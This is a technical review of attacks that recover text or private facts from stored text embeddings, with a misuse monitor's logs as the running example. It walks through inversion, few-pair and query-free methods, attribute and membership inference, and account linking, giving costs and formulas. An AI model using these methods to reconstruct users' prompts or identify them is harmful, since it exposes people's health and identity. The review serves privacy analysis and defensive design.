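Elaasar and Lopes found the health-related prompts by searching a public collection of instructions for words such as "doctor", "drug" and "symptom", so these prompts are questions about health rather than patients' records. Many may follow patterns like "What are the symptoms of…", which a language model could partly complete without the embedding. The study did not test how often an attacker could guess the prompts without the embedding, so it cannot show how much of the 47.4% exact-match rate comes from leakage. Guessing can hardly explain most of that rate, though, because an exact match also has to name the right disease.

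A reconstructed prompt can fail an exact-match test and still expose the user. Elaasar and Lopes give an example in which the question "What are the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults?" came back as a question about the symptoms and treatment of type 2 diabetes, so anyone reading it would know what the user was worried about.

They trained each attack only once and report no margins of error, so small differences in the table mean little. They also warn against using the table to rank encoders by privacy, because a different attack might produce a different order. The encoder with the longest embeddings, text-embedding-3-small, leaked the most, but this does not show that length caused the leakage, because the encoders differ in many other ways and the study did not test shorter embeddings from the same encoder.

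Code was the hardest category to recover for all three encoders, perhaps because a single wrong bracket or variable name spoils the match. In one example, the recovered version of a function that adds two numbers had the right name, but different variable names and a final line that would not run. A misuse monitor will process plenty of code, especially if it looks for cyberattacks, and users' code often contains passwords. Seputis and colleagues tested the attack on isolated passwords, using 1,000 real leaked ones at each of three strengths. The attack on text-embedding-ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, although it had not been trained on passwords. The version for GTR-base recovered none. A password inside a longer prompt would presumably be harder to recover.

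### What the attack costs

Elaasar and Lopes trained an inverter for text-embedding-3-small in 13 hours and a corrector in 48 hours on five RTX 6000 Ada workstation graphics cards. That is about 308 GPU-hours, or roughly $300 at an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour. Morris and colleagues trained their slowest model in about two days on four older cards, and they estimate that embedding five million training documents cost $35.

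The attacker needs to do this only once per encoder and can then attack every embedding the encoder has produced. Elaasar and Lopes spent about four seconds on each prompt using one GPU, including the queries to OpenAI. At that speed, a million prompts would take 48 days on one GPU or six days on eight. Beam search would take longer, but the attacker could reserve it for the most promising targets.

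For some encoders, the attacker can skip training an attack model. Morris and colleagues published trained attack models for GTR-base and text-embedding-ada-002, and Seputis and colleagues used these for all their tests. Elaasar and Lopes released their code but not their trained models, so an attacker needs a few days to train new ones.

### An attack that stops querying the encoder

Vec2text has to query the encoder throughout the attack, so a provider with a private encoder might notice thousands of odd queries from one account, or cut off access after a theft. In *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Xiao (2026), who works at the encoder maker Jina AI, describes an attack that needs the encoder only beforehand, to produce training pairs.

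The attack starts with 32 blank positions. At each step, a model predicts tokens for all the positions at once and can blank out its least confident predictions to try them again. Unlike a model that writes from left to right, it can revise an early word to fit a later one. The stolen embedding guides the model by setting how much each layer scales and shifts its internal values. Eight passes through the model can produce a complete text.

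In Xiao's headline result, the model predicted 81.3% of tokens correctly for Qwen3-Embedding, a recent open encoder. This figure comes from the training data, and Xiao warns in the paper against treating it as test performance, but Xiao's blog post gives the number without the warning. The best exact-match rate in the paper is 13.1%. A language model that wrote fluent text without seeing the embedding got only 2.1% of tokens right, so the embedding contributes most of what the attack recovers.

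Xiao attributes the gap between this attack and vec2text to the fact that this attack doesn't check whether its text would produce the stolen embedding. This agrees with a test by Morris and colleagues, in which removing the check cut exact recovery from 52% to 4.2%. Cutting off access to the encoder after a theft should therefore reduce the risk somewhat. But the attacker may be able to train a copy of the encoder on text-embedding pairs collected earlier and check guesses against that. Both papers suggest this, but neither tests it.

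### Whether long prompts are safer

A provider might object that these experiments use single sentences, while real users paste in contracts, medical letters and whole files of code. Longer texts are indeed much harder to recover exactly. From text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings, vec2text exactly recovered 60.9% of texts averaging 32 tokens but only 8% of those averaging 81.

Part of this fall would occur even if accuracy per token stayed constant. If the attack gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it recovers a text of *n* tokens exactly with probability *pⁿ*. A rate of 60.9% at 32 tokens implies *p* ≈ 0.985, which would give about 28% at 81 tokens. The actual rate was less than a third of that, so accuracy per token must also fall with length. One likely reason is that an embedding of fixed size has less room for each token of a longer text.

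The attack still recovers many of the words. The table shows results for text-embedding-ada-002 on several public collections, alongside the scores Seputis and colleagues got when they repeated the tests.

| Texts | Average tokens | BLEU, Morris and colleagues | BLEU, Seputis and colleagues | Token F1, Morris and colleagues | Token F1, Seputis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
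| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| MS MARCO web passages | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Wikipedia passages | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| News articles, cut to 128 tokens | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

The two studies' results agree on short texts and on web passages, the kind of text Morris and colleagues trained this attack on. The results differ on longer texts of other kinds. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original tests used different versions of the attack model and sometimes as few as 90 samples. The lower figures seem safer to rely on. At 128 tokens, much of the overlap probably consists of common words.

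Part of the apparent protection comes from the attack models rather than the embeddings. Seputis and colleagues found that these models generally do best near the length they were trained on. The model for texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of passages cut to 32 tokens, while Morris and colleagues' 32-token model recovered 60.9%. Length doesn't fully explain this gap, because the 128-token model did very well on the even shorter Quora questions. Perhaps it does worse on passages that stop mid-sentence. A thief who knows the typical length of a monitor's prompts can train for it. The attack in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), which needs no training for a particular encoder, was less affected by length. Its token F1 stayed near 50 from 16 to 128 tokens, though the similarity between the embeddings fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

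Newer models can recover the gist of much longer texts. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) worked with summaries of clinical trials that averaged 304 tokens. They trained a small network to translate an encoder's embeddings into vectors that Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, can take as input. Llama could then rewrite a summary from its embedding, explain it in plain language or compare two trials. The embeddings of the reconstructed summaries had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to those of the originals, compared with 0.70 for Vec2text as published and 0.77 for Vec2text after further training on such summaries.

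These scores don't show whether a reconstruction has the right drug or the right number of patients, and two different trials may already have fairly similar embeddings. Ondov and colleagues trained their model on about 190,000 trial summaries in much the same format, so mixed prompts would be harder to reconstruct. They wanted to make embeddings easier to interpret, not to steal data. Still, their model shows that vec2text breaks down on long texts partly because of weaknesses in vec2text itself.

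Long prompts are therefore much safer from word-for-word recovery, but a thief may still learn what they are about. A store of prompts will also contain many short ones, such as Priya Nair's sentence, and storing them alongside long contracts does not make them harder to recover. Clio's short summaries are close to the length that vec2text handles best.

### Splitting conversations into pieces

Encoders accept only a limited number of tokens, so a monitor may have to split a long conversation before embedding it. A single embedding of a long conversation may also hide a harmful request, such as one for ransomware in the middle of 20 pages of ordinary code. Embedding each paragraph separately makes that request easier to find. A monitor that embeds each message as it arrives is already splitting the conversation.

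Splitting a text also removes most of the protection that length provides. Ondov and colleagues tested this by dividing each trial summary into sections, such as methods and results, and embedding each section separately. The published version of vec2text scored 0.70 on whole summaries and 0.82 when it inverted the sections and joined the results. Further training on sections did not improve the score. The researchers did not count recovered names or exact matches, and no one seems to have published a test on split chatbot conversations.

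Suppose a monitor splits a 320-token conversation into ten pieces of 32 tokens. As a rough estimate, a thief would recover about six of the ten pieces exactly at the 60.9% rate for text-embedding-ada-002, and about nine at the 92% rate for GTR-base. If the pieces were independent, the chance of recovering all ten would be below 1% for text-embedding-ada-002 and 43% for GTR-base. But six pieces would usually be enough to understand the conversation, and a language model could use them to guess at the rest. Recovery rates for real conversations would probably be lower, because these rates come from texts similar to the attack's training data.

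The way the text is split can also help the thief. If every piece has the same length, the thief can train an attack for that length. Many systems overlap neighbouring pieces to avoid cutting sentences in half, so the thief gets two embeddings of the same words and can check one reconstruction against the other. Labels that record the conversation and the order of the pieces let the thief put the text back together. If the monitor splits code line by line, a password may end up in a piece with almost nothing else, which is much closer to the conditions in which Seputis and colleagues recovered a third of the easy passwords.

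A designer should therefore choose the size of the pieces for privacy as well as detection. A monitor that only matches prompts against known attacks can use small pieces, because it doesn't have to keep their embeddings. If analysts also need to search past traffic, the monitor could store one embedding per conversation. Those embeddings would reveal the subject of many conversations but far less of their wording, except when a conversation is a single short prompt.

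## Recovering prompts with little data or an unknown encoder

Vec2text works because the attacker can use the encoder freely, first to make millions of matched pairs of texts and embeddings and then to check each guess. A provider could prevent this by keeping its encoder secret, either by using a public encoder without saying which one or by running one that nobody outside the company can query. Researchers have since built attacks that need much less than vec2text does, including one that needs only a large number of stolen embeddings. Secrecy still helps, because these attacks recover far less of the wording, but they can reveal what a prompt was about.

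### Working out which encoder the provider uses

Hiding the name of a public encoder gives little protection. The length of the stolen embeddings narrows down which encoder produced them. Of the 13 open encoders that Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) worked with in *Embedding Inference Attack*, one returns 2,560 numbers, two return 1,024, and six return 768, the most common length. A thief who knows the text behind a single stolen embedding can run that text through each candidate and see which one returns the same numbers. The thief can then train vec2text for that encoder.

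Raelijohn and colleagues show that an attacker can identify an encoder without seeing any embeddings at all. Their target is a search system that embeds a question and returns the closest few documents from a public collection. The attacker embeds the same collection with every candidate encoder, sends the system a question, and compares the documents that come back with those each candidate would have picked. The measure is the Jaccard index:

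$$J = \frac{|S_v \cap S_c|}{|S_v \cup S_c|}$$

Here *S*ᵥ is the set of documents the system returned and *S*꜀ is the candidate's set. *J* equals 1 only if the two sets are identical, so any lower value rules the candidate out. When the system returned three documents per question, 1,249 of 7,433 computer-written questions could each distinguish the right encoder from all the others. All 11 strings of random letters could also do this, probably because training doesn't determine where an encoder places such strings, so different encoders place them differently.

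This attack fits a search engine better than a misuse monitor. A monitor doesn't return documents to the people it watches. The attacker also needs a copy of the collection, and anyone with a copy of a log of private prompts would already have the prompts. The attack could work on a contractor's search tool for a library of published attack prompts. Raelijohn and colleagues also assume that the attacker's list includes the right encoder, and they did not test commercial encoders.

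### Attacks that need queries but no training

A provider may instead have built its own encoder and let a partner company or contractor send it a limited number of texts. An attacker with that access who can make 10,000 queries a day would need 500 days to collect five million pairs for training vec2text, but two newer attacks don't require that training.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* describes an attack called ZSinvert. The attacker gives a general-purpose language model an open-ended instruction. As the model writes a rough text, the attacker embeds possible continuations and keeps those whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the stolen one. The attacker then asks the model to paraphrase and correct the best text so far, using the same search to guide each new version. In tests on several encoders, ZSinvert recovered key information about the original texts.

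Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, reduce the number of queries by estimating most of the encoder's answers. The attacker has a small language model and a public encoder, and builds the text one token at a time:

1. The language model proposes up to 1,000 varied next tokens.
2. The attacker embeds each resulting text with the public encoder and uses a linear map (a grid of weights) to estimate the embedding that the secret encoder would return.
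3. The attacker sends the most promising texts to the secret encoder and gets their true embeddings. The share sent shrinks as the text grows.
4. The attacker refits the map to all the answers so far, scores every candidate again and keeps the ten best texts.

The score combines the token's probability under the language model with how close the estimated embedding is to the stolen one. Closeness gets more weight as the map's estimates become more accurate, which keeps an inaccurate early map from determining the text.

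Zero2Text used about 2,180 queries per stolen text. An attacker limited to 10,000 queries a day could attack four or five prompts daily, too few to recover a whole log but enough to target a few chosen people. Against text-embedding-3-small, it scored a ROUGE-L of 25.6 out of 100 on both general web passages and medical articles. A stronger public encoder raised the score on web passages to 29.3. In one example, the reconstruction of a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, named the protocol and described its purpose in different words.

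Kim and colleagues report much lower scores for vec2text, around 8 or 9 on the web passages. But they trained it on only 1,000 pairs instead of the usual millions, so their comparison applies to an attacker who can't collect more. An attacker with unlimited queries would still do better with vec2text.

### Attacks that need a few leaked pairs

Matched pairs of prompts and embeddings remain a risk even if a provider blocks all outside queries to its encoder. Keeping embeddings longer than the text is one way to leak these pairs. An attacker can also create them by becoming a customer, even if the encoder stays secret. They could send 1,000 ordinary prompts from their own account and, if they later steal the log, use the account number or time to find those prompts' embeddings.

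Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, use leaked pairs of texts and embeddings to build a substitute for the secret encoder from a public encoder and a small added layer that adjusts its output. They train the substitute on the leaked pairs to give each text the same embedding as the secret encoder did and to preserve the similarities between texts. The attacker can then embed any amount of public text with the substitute and train a language model to turn the embeddings back into text. They also train another network to distinguish the substitute's embeddings from the stolen ones, and train the substitute to make that network fail, so that the language model works on both.

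With 8,000 leaked pairs from text-embedding-ada-002, this attack scored a ROUGE-L of 22 on Wikipedia text and 13 on longer news texts. Li and colleagues' older method, trained on the leaked pairs alone, scored 14 and 6. The attacker didn't need to guess the encoder, since using a different public encoder inside the substitute changed the results by less than two percentage points.

The attack did far better on clinical notes. Huang and colleagues gave it 4,000 leaked notes and used it to reconstruct the first sentences of others. It recovered 99% of patients' ages (compared with 8% for the older method), 79% of diseases (19%) and 65% of medical histories (17%). The gap was smaller for patients' sexes, at 99% compared with 95%.

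These figures need some caution because the leaked notes came from the same collection as the targets, and such notes tend to open in the same way. In the three published examples, the reconstruction copies the original almost word for word, including abbreviations such as "pcm/icd", but replaces one or two ordinary words with synonyms. Huang and colleagues had added slightly reworded copies to the leaked data. The language model may just have learned to reword from these copies, but the same pattern would appear if the leaked notes included near-duplicates of the targets.

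### How ALGEN uses 1,000 pairs or fewer

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, replace the substitute encoder with a single calculation. The attacker first trains a text generator on public text and embeddings from an encoder of their own, which takes about three hours on one GPU. To use it on stolen embeddings, they need a linear map **W** from the secret encoder's embeddings to their own. They embed the *b* leaked texts with their own encoder and choose the **W** that gives the smallest total squared error:

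$$\min_{\mathbf{W}} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \lVert \mathbf{e}_A^{\,i} - \mathbf{e}_V^{\,i}\mathbf{W} \rVert^2$$

Here **e**ᵥ is a leaked embedding and **e**_A is the attacker's embedding of the same text. If **E**ᵥ and **E**_A are tables with one embedding per row, the solution is

$$\mathbf{W} = (\mathbf{E}_V^{\top}\mathbf{E}_V)^{-1}\mathbf{E}_V^{\top}\mathbf{E}_A$$

The attacker multiplies each stolen embedding by **W** and gives the result to the generator. (Zero2Text solves nearly the same problem in the other direction, with a penalty on large weights.)

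The inverse in this formula exists only if there are at least as many leaked pairs as dimensions in an embedding. With fewer pairs, a generalized inverse replaces it and gives the smallest weights that fit them. Any part of an embedding that is perpendicular to all the leaked embeddings then has no effect on the map's output.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the attacker has one leaked pair, with **e**ᵥ = (0.6, 0.8) and **e**_A = (1, 0). The map sends a stolen embedding (0.8, 0.6) to (0.96, 0), which points the same way as the leaked text's embedding. Any other stolen embedding would give the same result except for its length or sign. If the attacker gets a second pair that links (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 1), the same stolen embedding goes to (0.96, 0.28). The direction of the result now depends on the stolen embedding, which gives the generator information about that particular text.

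A single leaked pair seems too little for a partly successful attack, because mathematically the generator then gets only one fact about the stolen text, which is how similar it is to the leaked one. Chen and colleagues claim that one pair is enough because it gives a ROUGE-L of about 10. But random embeddings scored 7 in the same test, so most of the 10 probably comes from common words.

Results are much stronger with more pairs. Thirty pairs gave a ROUGE-L above 20, and 1,000 pairs gave 41 for two OpenAI encoders and 46 for the open encoder T5. The generator scored only 54 on embeddings from the attacker's own encoder, which need no mapping, so the map loses fairly little and a better generator would probably recover more.

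Some of this success comes from text that the generator could have learned in training. The test texts came from the same web collection as its training data, and the published examples include notices that appear on many pages. ALGEN reproduced a standard TripAdvisor notice almost perfectly. But in an advertisement for flights from Hermosillo, Mexico, it changed the city to Las Vegas and left the rest of the sentence nearly intact. For text-embedding-ada-002, the F1 score for names, dates, numbers and similar items was only 22.

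ALGEN also does worse when the texts differ from its training data. Its ROUGE-L for text-embedding-ada-002 fell to 19 on search-engine passages. When Kim and colleagues took the 1,000 leaked pairs from a different kind of text than the target texts, ALGEN scored 14 to 16 across four encoders. The transfer attack scored about 6, but it had far fewer pairs than in Huang and colleagues' tests. An attacker who gets pairs by sending their own prompts could partly avoid this problem by writing prompts similar to their victims'.

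Writing in a language other than English offers little protection. With a generator trained on the right language, Chen and colleagues scored 24 on English passages, 23 on French and 21 on Spanish. German scored only 10, but the German generator also did poorly on the attacker's own embeddings, so the low score is weak evidence that German text is more private. A generator trained on English often reconstructs French text in English. One turned a French definition of an organic compound containing only carbon into "a chemical compound composed of carbon". Word-matching scores miss most of this leak, but an attacker who doesn't read French might prefer the English version. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, summarizes research suggesting that encoders built for many languages may even be easier to attack.

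### An attack that needs only embeddings

The hardest case for an attacker is a stolen file of embeddings with no text, no account numbers and no access to the encoder. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, attack such a file with a method called vec2vec. It assumes that encoders trained in similar ways arrange texts in similar patterns, even though their numbers look unrelated. If texts about cancer are close to texts about sick leave in one encoder's embeddings, they should be close in another's too. With enough embeddings, an attacker may be able to match the pattern in the stolen file to the pattern produced by an encoder they can use.

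Vec2vec trains networks that translate embeddings from the unknown encoder to a known one and back. The attacker has no correct translations to learn from, so the training uses indirect tests. Translated embeddings must look real to a network trained to spot fakes, and two texts that were similar before translation must still be similar afterwards. An embedding translated there and back must also return to where it started, which means keeping this quantity small:

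$$\lVert F_2(F_1(\mathbf{x})) - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2$$

*F*₁ translates a stolen embedding **x** into the known encoder's space, and *F*₂ translates it back. Removing the similarity test or the round-trip test reduced the translations to roughly chance level.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million embeddings from each of two encoders, one treated as unknown, using different passages for each. They translated new embeddings from the unknown encoder and looked for the closest match among 8,192 true embeddings from the known one. The closest match came from the right text in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of text encoders. In a test with one pair, using only 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder, which a busy monitor would collect quickly, lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%. With 10,000, accuracy was only 1%.

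To recover text, the researchers applied ZSinvert to the translated embeddings and used GPT-4o to judge whether each result revealed information from the original. For the best pairs of encoders, GPT-4o judged that as many as 80% of the results for 50 emails from the energy company Enron did, and 67% of those for tweets. The reconstructions are rough. For example, an email about "Enron Bashing on Frontline" was reconstructed as text about a "NROn" employee's complaint to the public.

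A thief would face two difficulties that these tests leave out. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on embeddings of Wikipedia-based text from both encoders, then applied it to emails, tweets and medical records. A thief with only a stolen log of prompt embeddings couldn't get Wikipedia embeddings from the secret encoder. They would have to train on the stolen embeddings and hope that their own public text was similar enough to the prompts. Training is also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several runs. Without pairs, a thief can't measure accuracy and would have to use indirect signs to choose a run.

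Accuracy on unfamiliar text also varied widely. On medical records, vec2vec found the right match every time for two encoders built on the same underlying model, but only about 1% of the time for some unrelated encoders. All the encoders were public, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on one that a provider trained for its own use. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task. Further work could make the attack easier, including on logs that have already been stolen.

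### Whether learning the subject counts as success

Without free use of the encoder, attackers mostly get loose paraphrases, often with the wrong names. A provider could conclude from these scores that keeping the encoder secret solves the problem.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* judges an attack by whether it reveals confidential content, even if it doesn't recover the exact wording. Its threat model assumes the attacker wants that content, so a paraphrase that reveals it is harmful. The three Cornell researchers who wrote the paper also worked on vec2vec, and the GPT-4o test on the Enron emails applies the same standard.

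They are right about the harm, but a yes-or-no judgment is a lenient way to measure it. In one example from Jha and colleagues, an expense report awaiting approval came back as an "upcoming expense statement" with a garbled date. A judge could reasonably count that as a leak, yet a thief would learn almost nothing from it. Many company emails concern meetings, money or trades, so a vague email written without any embedding might also match some of them. The 80% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the score for such guesses.

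For a misuse monitor, the value of a secret encoder again depends on whether the store holds account numbers. If it does, secrecy does little to protect Priya Nair, since a loose paraphrase of her prompt is enough to expose her illness. If it doesn't, the thief has to recover her name from the embedding itself, so keeping the encoder secret helps, as long as no text-embedding pairs leak.

The table lists what each attack requires. Its entry for ALGEN differs from the one in a similar table by Raelijohn and colleagues, which lists only leaked embeddings, because ALGEN's least-squares step also needs the corresponding texts.

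| Attack | Queries to the encoder | Matched pairs | Knowledge of the encoder | Best reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding Inference Attack | None directly, but searches of a system that uses it | None | A list of candidates that includes it | Identified the encoder among 13, with one well-chosen search |
| ZSinvert | Yes, throughout | None | None | Recovered key information about the texts, for several encoders |
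| Zero2Text | About 2,180 per text | None | None | ROUGE-L of 29 on web passages |
| Transfer attack | None | 4,000 to 8,000 | None | 79% of diseases and 99% of ages in first sentences of clinical notes |
| ALGEN | None | Up to 1,000 | None | ROUGE-L of 46 on web text similar to its training data |
| Vec2vec | None | None, but about 50,000 or more embeddings | None | GPT-4o found leaked information in up to 80% of 50 emails |

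## Inferring sensitive facts and identities without recovering the text

When Elaasar and Lopes attacked short health prompts with Vec2text, it failed to recover more than half of them word for word. The people who wrote those prompts may still be at risk. An attacker may want only one fact, such as whether Priya Nair is ill or which of several accounts are hers, and can often infer it from the embeddings without recovering the text.

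### Predicting health, politics or authorship

In attribute inference, the attacker collects embeddings of texts for which they already know some sensitive fact, then trains a classifier to predict that fact from other embeddings. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a prompt concerns the user's own illness, a simple classifier computes

$$\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \mathbf{e}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e} + b))}$$

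Here **e** is the embedding, and training chooses the weights **w** and the constant *b* to give high probabilities to the examples labelled "yes" and low ones to the rest. A misuse classifier that runs on embeddings works the same way, with "asks for ransomware" in place of "is ill". If such a classifier does well on the stored embeddings, a thief's classifier for illness will probably do well too.

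Song and Raghunathan tested the attack on authorship, which a sentence rarely states outright. They trained a linear classifier on 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each of 100 to 800 book authors and counted a prediction as correct if the true author was among the top five. The classifier was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods when it used embeddings from encoders trained on neighbouring sentences. They suggest this is because neighbouring sentences usually share an author, so an encoder that learns to give neighbours similar embeddings also tends to give similar embeddings to sentences by the same author.

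Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, did without labelled examples. Their attacker lists possible values *v* of an attribute, such as "doctor" and "footballer", embeds each one and picks the closest to the stolen embedding:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos(\mathbf{e}, \Phi(v))$$

An encoder's owner might refuse to embed one-word texts, so the researchers also tested a workaround. The attacker roughly reconstructs the text, then uses a different encoder to compare the reconstruction with the candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the open encoder BGE-Large-en.

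| Attribute | Source of the texts | Direct comparison | Best result by the detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationality | Wikipedia biographies | 95 | 94 |
| Occupation | Wikipedia biographies | 95 | 94 |
| Legal term | EU legal texts | 76 | 55 |
| Date of birth | Wikipedia biographies | 74 | 76 |
| Criminal charge | US criminal cases | 72 | 53 |
| Outcome of the visit | Emergency-room notes | 54 | 52 |
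| Blood pressure | Emergency-room notes | 43 | 25 |

The criminal cases are the most worrying for a monitor because the direct comparison identified the right charge 72% of the time, even though the texts were too long for inversion to work well. They averaged 181 words, and the best reconstruction from the same encoder contained only about 32% of their words.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well an attacker could guess blindly. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how much the stored data improve on a guess based on how common each value is in the population. Zhu and colleagues give no such baseline. If the emergency-room visits had only two outcomes, admission and discharge, 54% would be little better than a coin toss. The 95% for nationality and occupation is also less surprising because the opening of a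 Wikipedia biography usually states both.

Suppose a thief has a million prompt embeddings, 1% of them from users describing their own cancer. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others would return 9,000 correct prompts and 19,800 wrong ones. About 31% of the flagged prompts would then be from users with cancer, compared with 1% of the whole store. The thief could run inversion attacks, which take more computation, on just this group. An insurer or blackmailer might not bother with inversion if the store also held account numbers.

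Less is known about whether embeddings reveal facts that users never mention, such as the political views of someone who only asks for help with spreadsheets. No recent study seems to have measured this on embeddings of real prompts. Authorship is the exception, and the newer work on it is about linking accounts that belong to the same person.

### Confirming a guess

An attacker who already suspects what a prompt said may have only a few candidates to test. An attacker with query access to the embedding model can embed each candidate and compare it with the stolen embeddings.

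An attacker who knows the exact wording of a prompt can be almost certain whether it is in a leaked log. An employer who suspects that someone pasted a confidential memo into a chatbot could embed the memo and search the log for a similarity of 1. This works for a memo of any length that fits within the encoder's limit. If the employee typed a question above the memo, the match would no longer be exact, but the similarity would probably stay high. If the monitor splits documents into pieces, some of the later pieces might still match exactly.

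Guessing a fact is harder when the attacker doesn't know the prompt's wording. The table below uses invented similarities to show an attacker trying to find out whether the stored prompt "I am Priya Nair and need a sick note for my chemotherapy" mentions chemotherapy or dialysis, and whether the writer is called Nair or Nayar.

| Wording of the guess | Nair, chemotherapy | Nair, dialysis | Nayar, chemotherapy |
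| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the stored prompt | 1.000 | 0.941 | 0.987 |
| "Please write a sick note for …, who is having …" | 0.872 | 0.835 | 0.866 |
| "… needs time off work for …" | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.818 |
| "Letter to my employer about my …, signed …" | 0.845 | 0.811 | 0.846 |

If the attacker has the exact wording, a gap of 0.013 between the two names is enough to tell them apart, because the same text gives the same embedding apart from tiny rounding differences. With other wordings, chemotherapy scores higher than dialysis every time, by 0.024 to 0.037. The gaps between the names are 0.006, −0.004 and −0.001, so the wording affects the score more than the name does, and the attacker learns nothing about the name.

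Even a consistent gap can mislead. The encoder might place chemotherapy closer than dialysis to every request for a sick note. The attacker can check this by writing prompts with known answers, embedding them and counting how often each size of gap occurs:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{chemo} \mid \text{gap})}{\Pr(\text{dialysis} \mid \text{gap})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{chemo})}{\Pr(\text{dialysis})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{gap} \mid \text{chemo})}{\Pr(\text{gap} \mid \text{dialysis})}$$

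A gap is weak evidence when prompts with the wrong detail produce it almost as often as prompts with the right one. The attacker also needs stronger evidence when there are more candidates. If the observed gap is four times as common for chemotherapy prompts as for prompts about the other treatment, and the two treatments were equally likely beforehand, chemotherapy is now 80% likely. With 1,000 equally likely names, the same four-to-one evidence for one name over each of the others raises its probability only from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

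In experiments, too, attacks do worse when they must make fine distinctions or search long lists. Zhu and colleagues' attack did much worse on blood pressure than on nationality. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News. They removed names and links, then embedded a short biography of each person. They measured confidence in a match by how much more similar the closest account was to the profile than the second closest, out of about 89,000. When they accepted only gaps large enough for 90% of matches to be right, they found 26.3% of the people. When they required 99%, they found 4.4%.

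Keeping the encoder secret is a good defence here, because the attacker then can't embed the candidates. Attacks that translate stolen embeddings into another encoder's space might still reveal broad topics, but they probably couldn't distinguish Nair from Nayar.

### Whether a text was in the encoder's training data

An attacker uses membership inference to find out whether a particular text was in the encoder's training data, not whether it is in the log. The attacker needs the text and query access to the encoder, but no stolen embeddings.

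Training makes the embeddings of neighbouring sentences more similar, so a pair that the encoder has seen may be slightly more similar than a comparable unseen pair. Song and Raghunathan trained encoders on 40 million sentences from half of a collection of 14,000 books. They then guessed that a text was in the training data if the similarity of its neighbouring sentences exceeded a threshold. They measured the attack's advantage, which is the share of training texts it flags minus the share of other texts it flags. Random guessing has an advantage of 0.

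For single pairs of sentences, the advantage was below 0.1. For whole books, it reached 0.3 when the books contained rare words and the attacker had tuned the similarity measure on books already known to be in or out of the training data. An attack has an advantage of 0.3 if, for example, it flags 60% of the training books and 30% of the others. If half of all the books were in the training data, two-thirds of the books it flagged would be training books.

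Recent evidence on text encoders is scarce. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) presents an attack on models that match text with other kinds of data. The attacker repeatedly searches, from random starting points, for an embedding that fits a person's details, then checks whether the results fit better and agree more closely than those for gibberish. The paper doesn't show that a current text encoder would leak in the same way.

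A monitor creates this risk if its designers train the encoder on users' prompts, perhaps to make it better at recognising attacks. Suppose they include Priya Nair's conversations and then give another company access to the encoder. Someone there who has copies of her messages could test whether they were in the training data, and so whether she used the service, even after the provider had deleted every prompt and embedding. Weak signals from individual messages could add up over a long history, as they did for books. A provider avoids this risk if it uses a public encoder without further training.

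### Linking one person's prompts across accounts

Removing account numbers from embeddings doesn't stop someone from grouping them by author, because people return to the same projects and worries and reuse the same phrases.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested on real conversations whether an attacker with past conversations from known users could identify who wrote later, anonymous ones. The main attack embeds every conversation with Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and assigns each anonymous one to the known user whose conversation has the most similar embedding, unless the similarity is too low. A company that receives another provider's embeddings could do the same by comparing them with embeddings of its own customers' prompts.

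On SWE-Chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, the attacks identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of the known users, compared with at most 5% for random guessing. Pham and colleagues had already removed usernames, repository names, file paths and web addresses. On WildChat, a large collection of general chatbot conversations, the attacks identified at least one conversation for about 10% of the known users, compared with 1% or less for guessing. For both datasets, the researchers set the threshold so that the attack wrongly matched at most 10% of the users who had no history.

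At that threshold, the WildChat result is weaker than it sounds. If an anonymous group contained equal numbers of known users and strangers, the attack would wrongly match about as many strangers as it correctly identified known users. The SWE-Chat result is much stronger by this test, but it rests on only about 30 developers. They also averaged 27 conversations each, compared with seven for WildChat users, which gave the attacker more chances.

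Another weakness is that Pham and colleagues identified WildChat users by a scrambled internet address and browser details. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) warns that addresses are far less reliable than account logins. A person who appears under several addresses would be harder to link. The paper also leaves out conversations from September 2024 onwards because automated prompts with identical templates flooded the data. Pham and colleagues used mainly these later conversations. They removed many duplicates, but any remaining templates would make their senders unusually easy to link.

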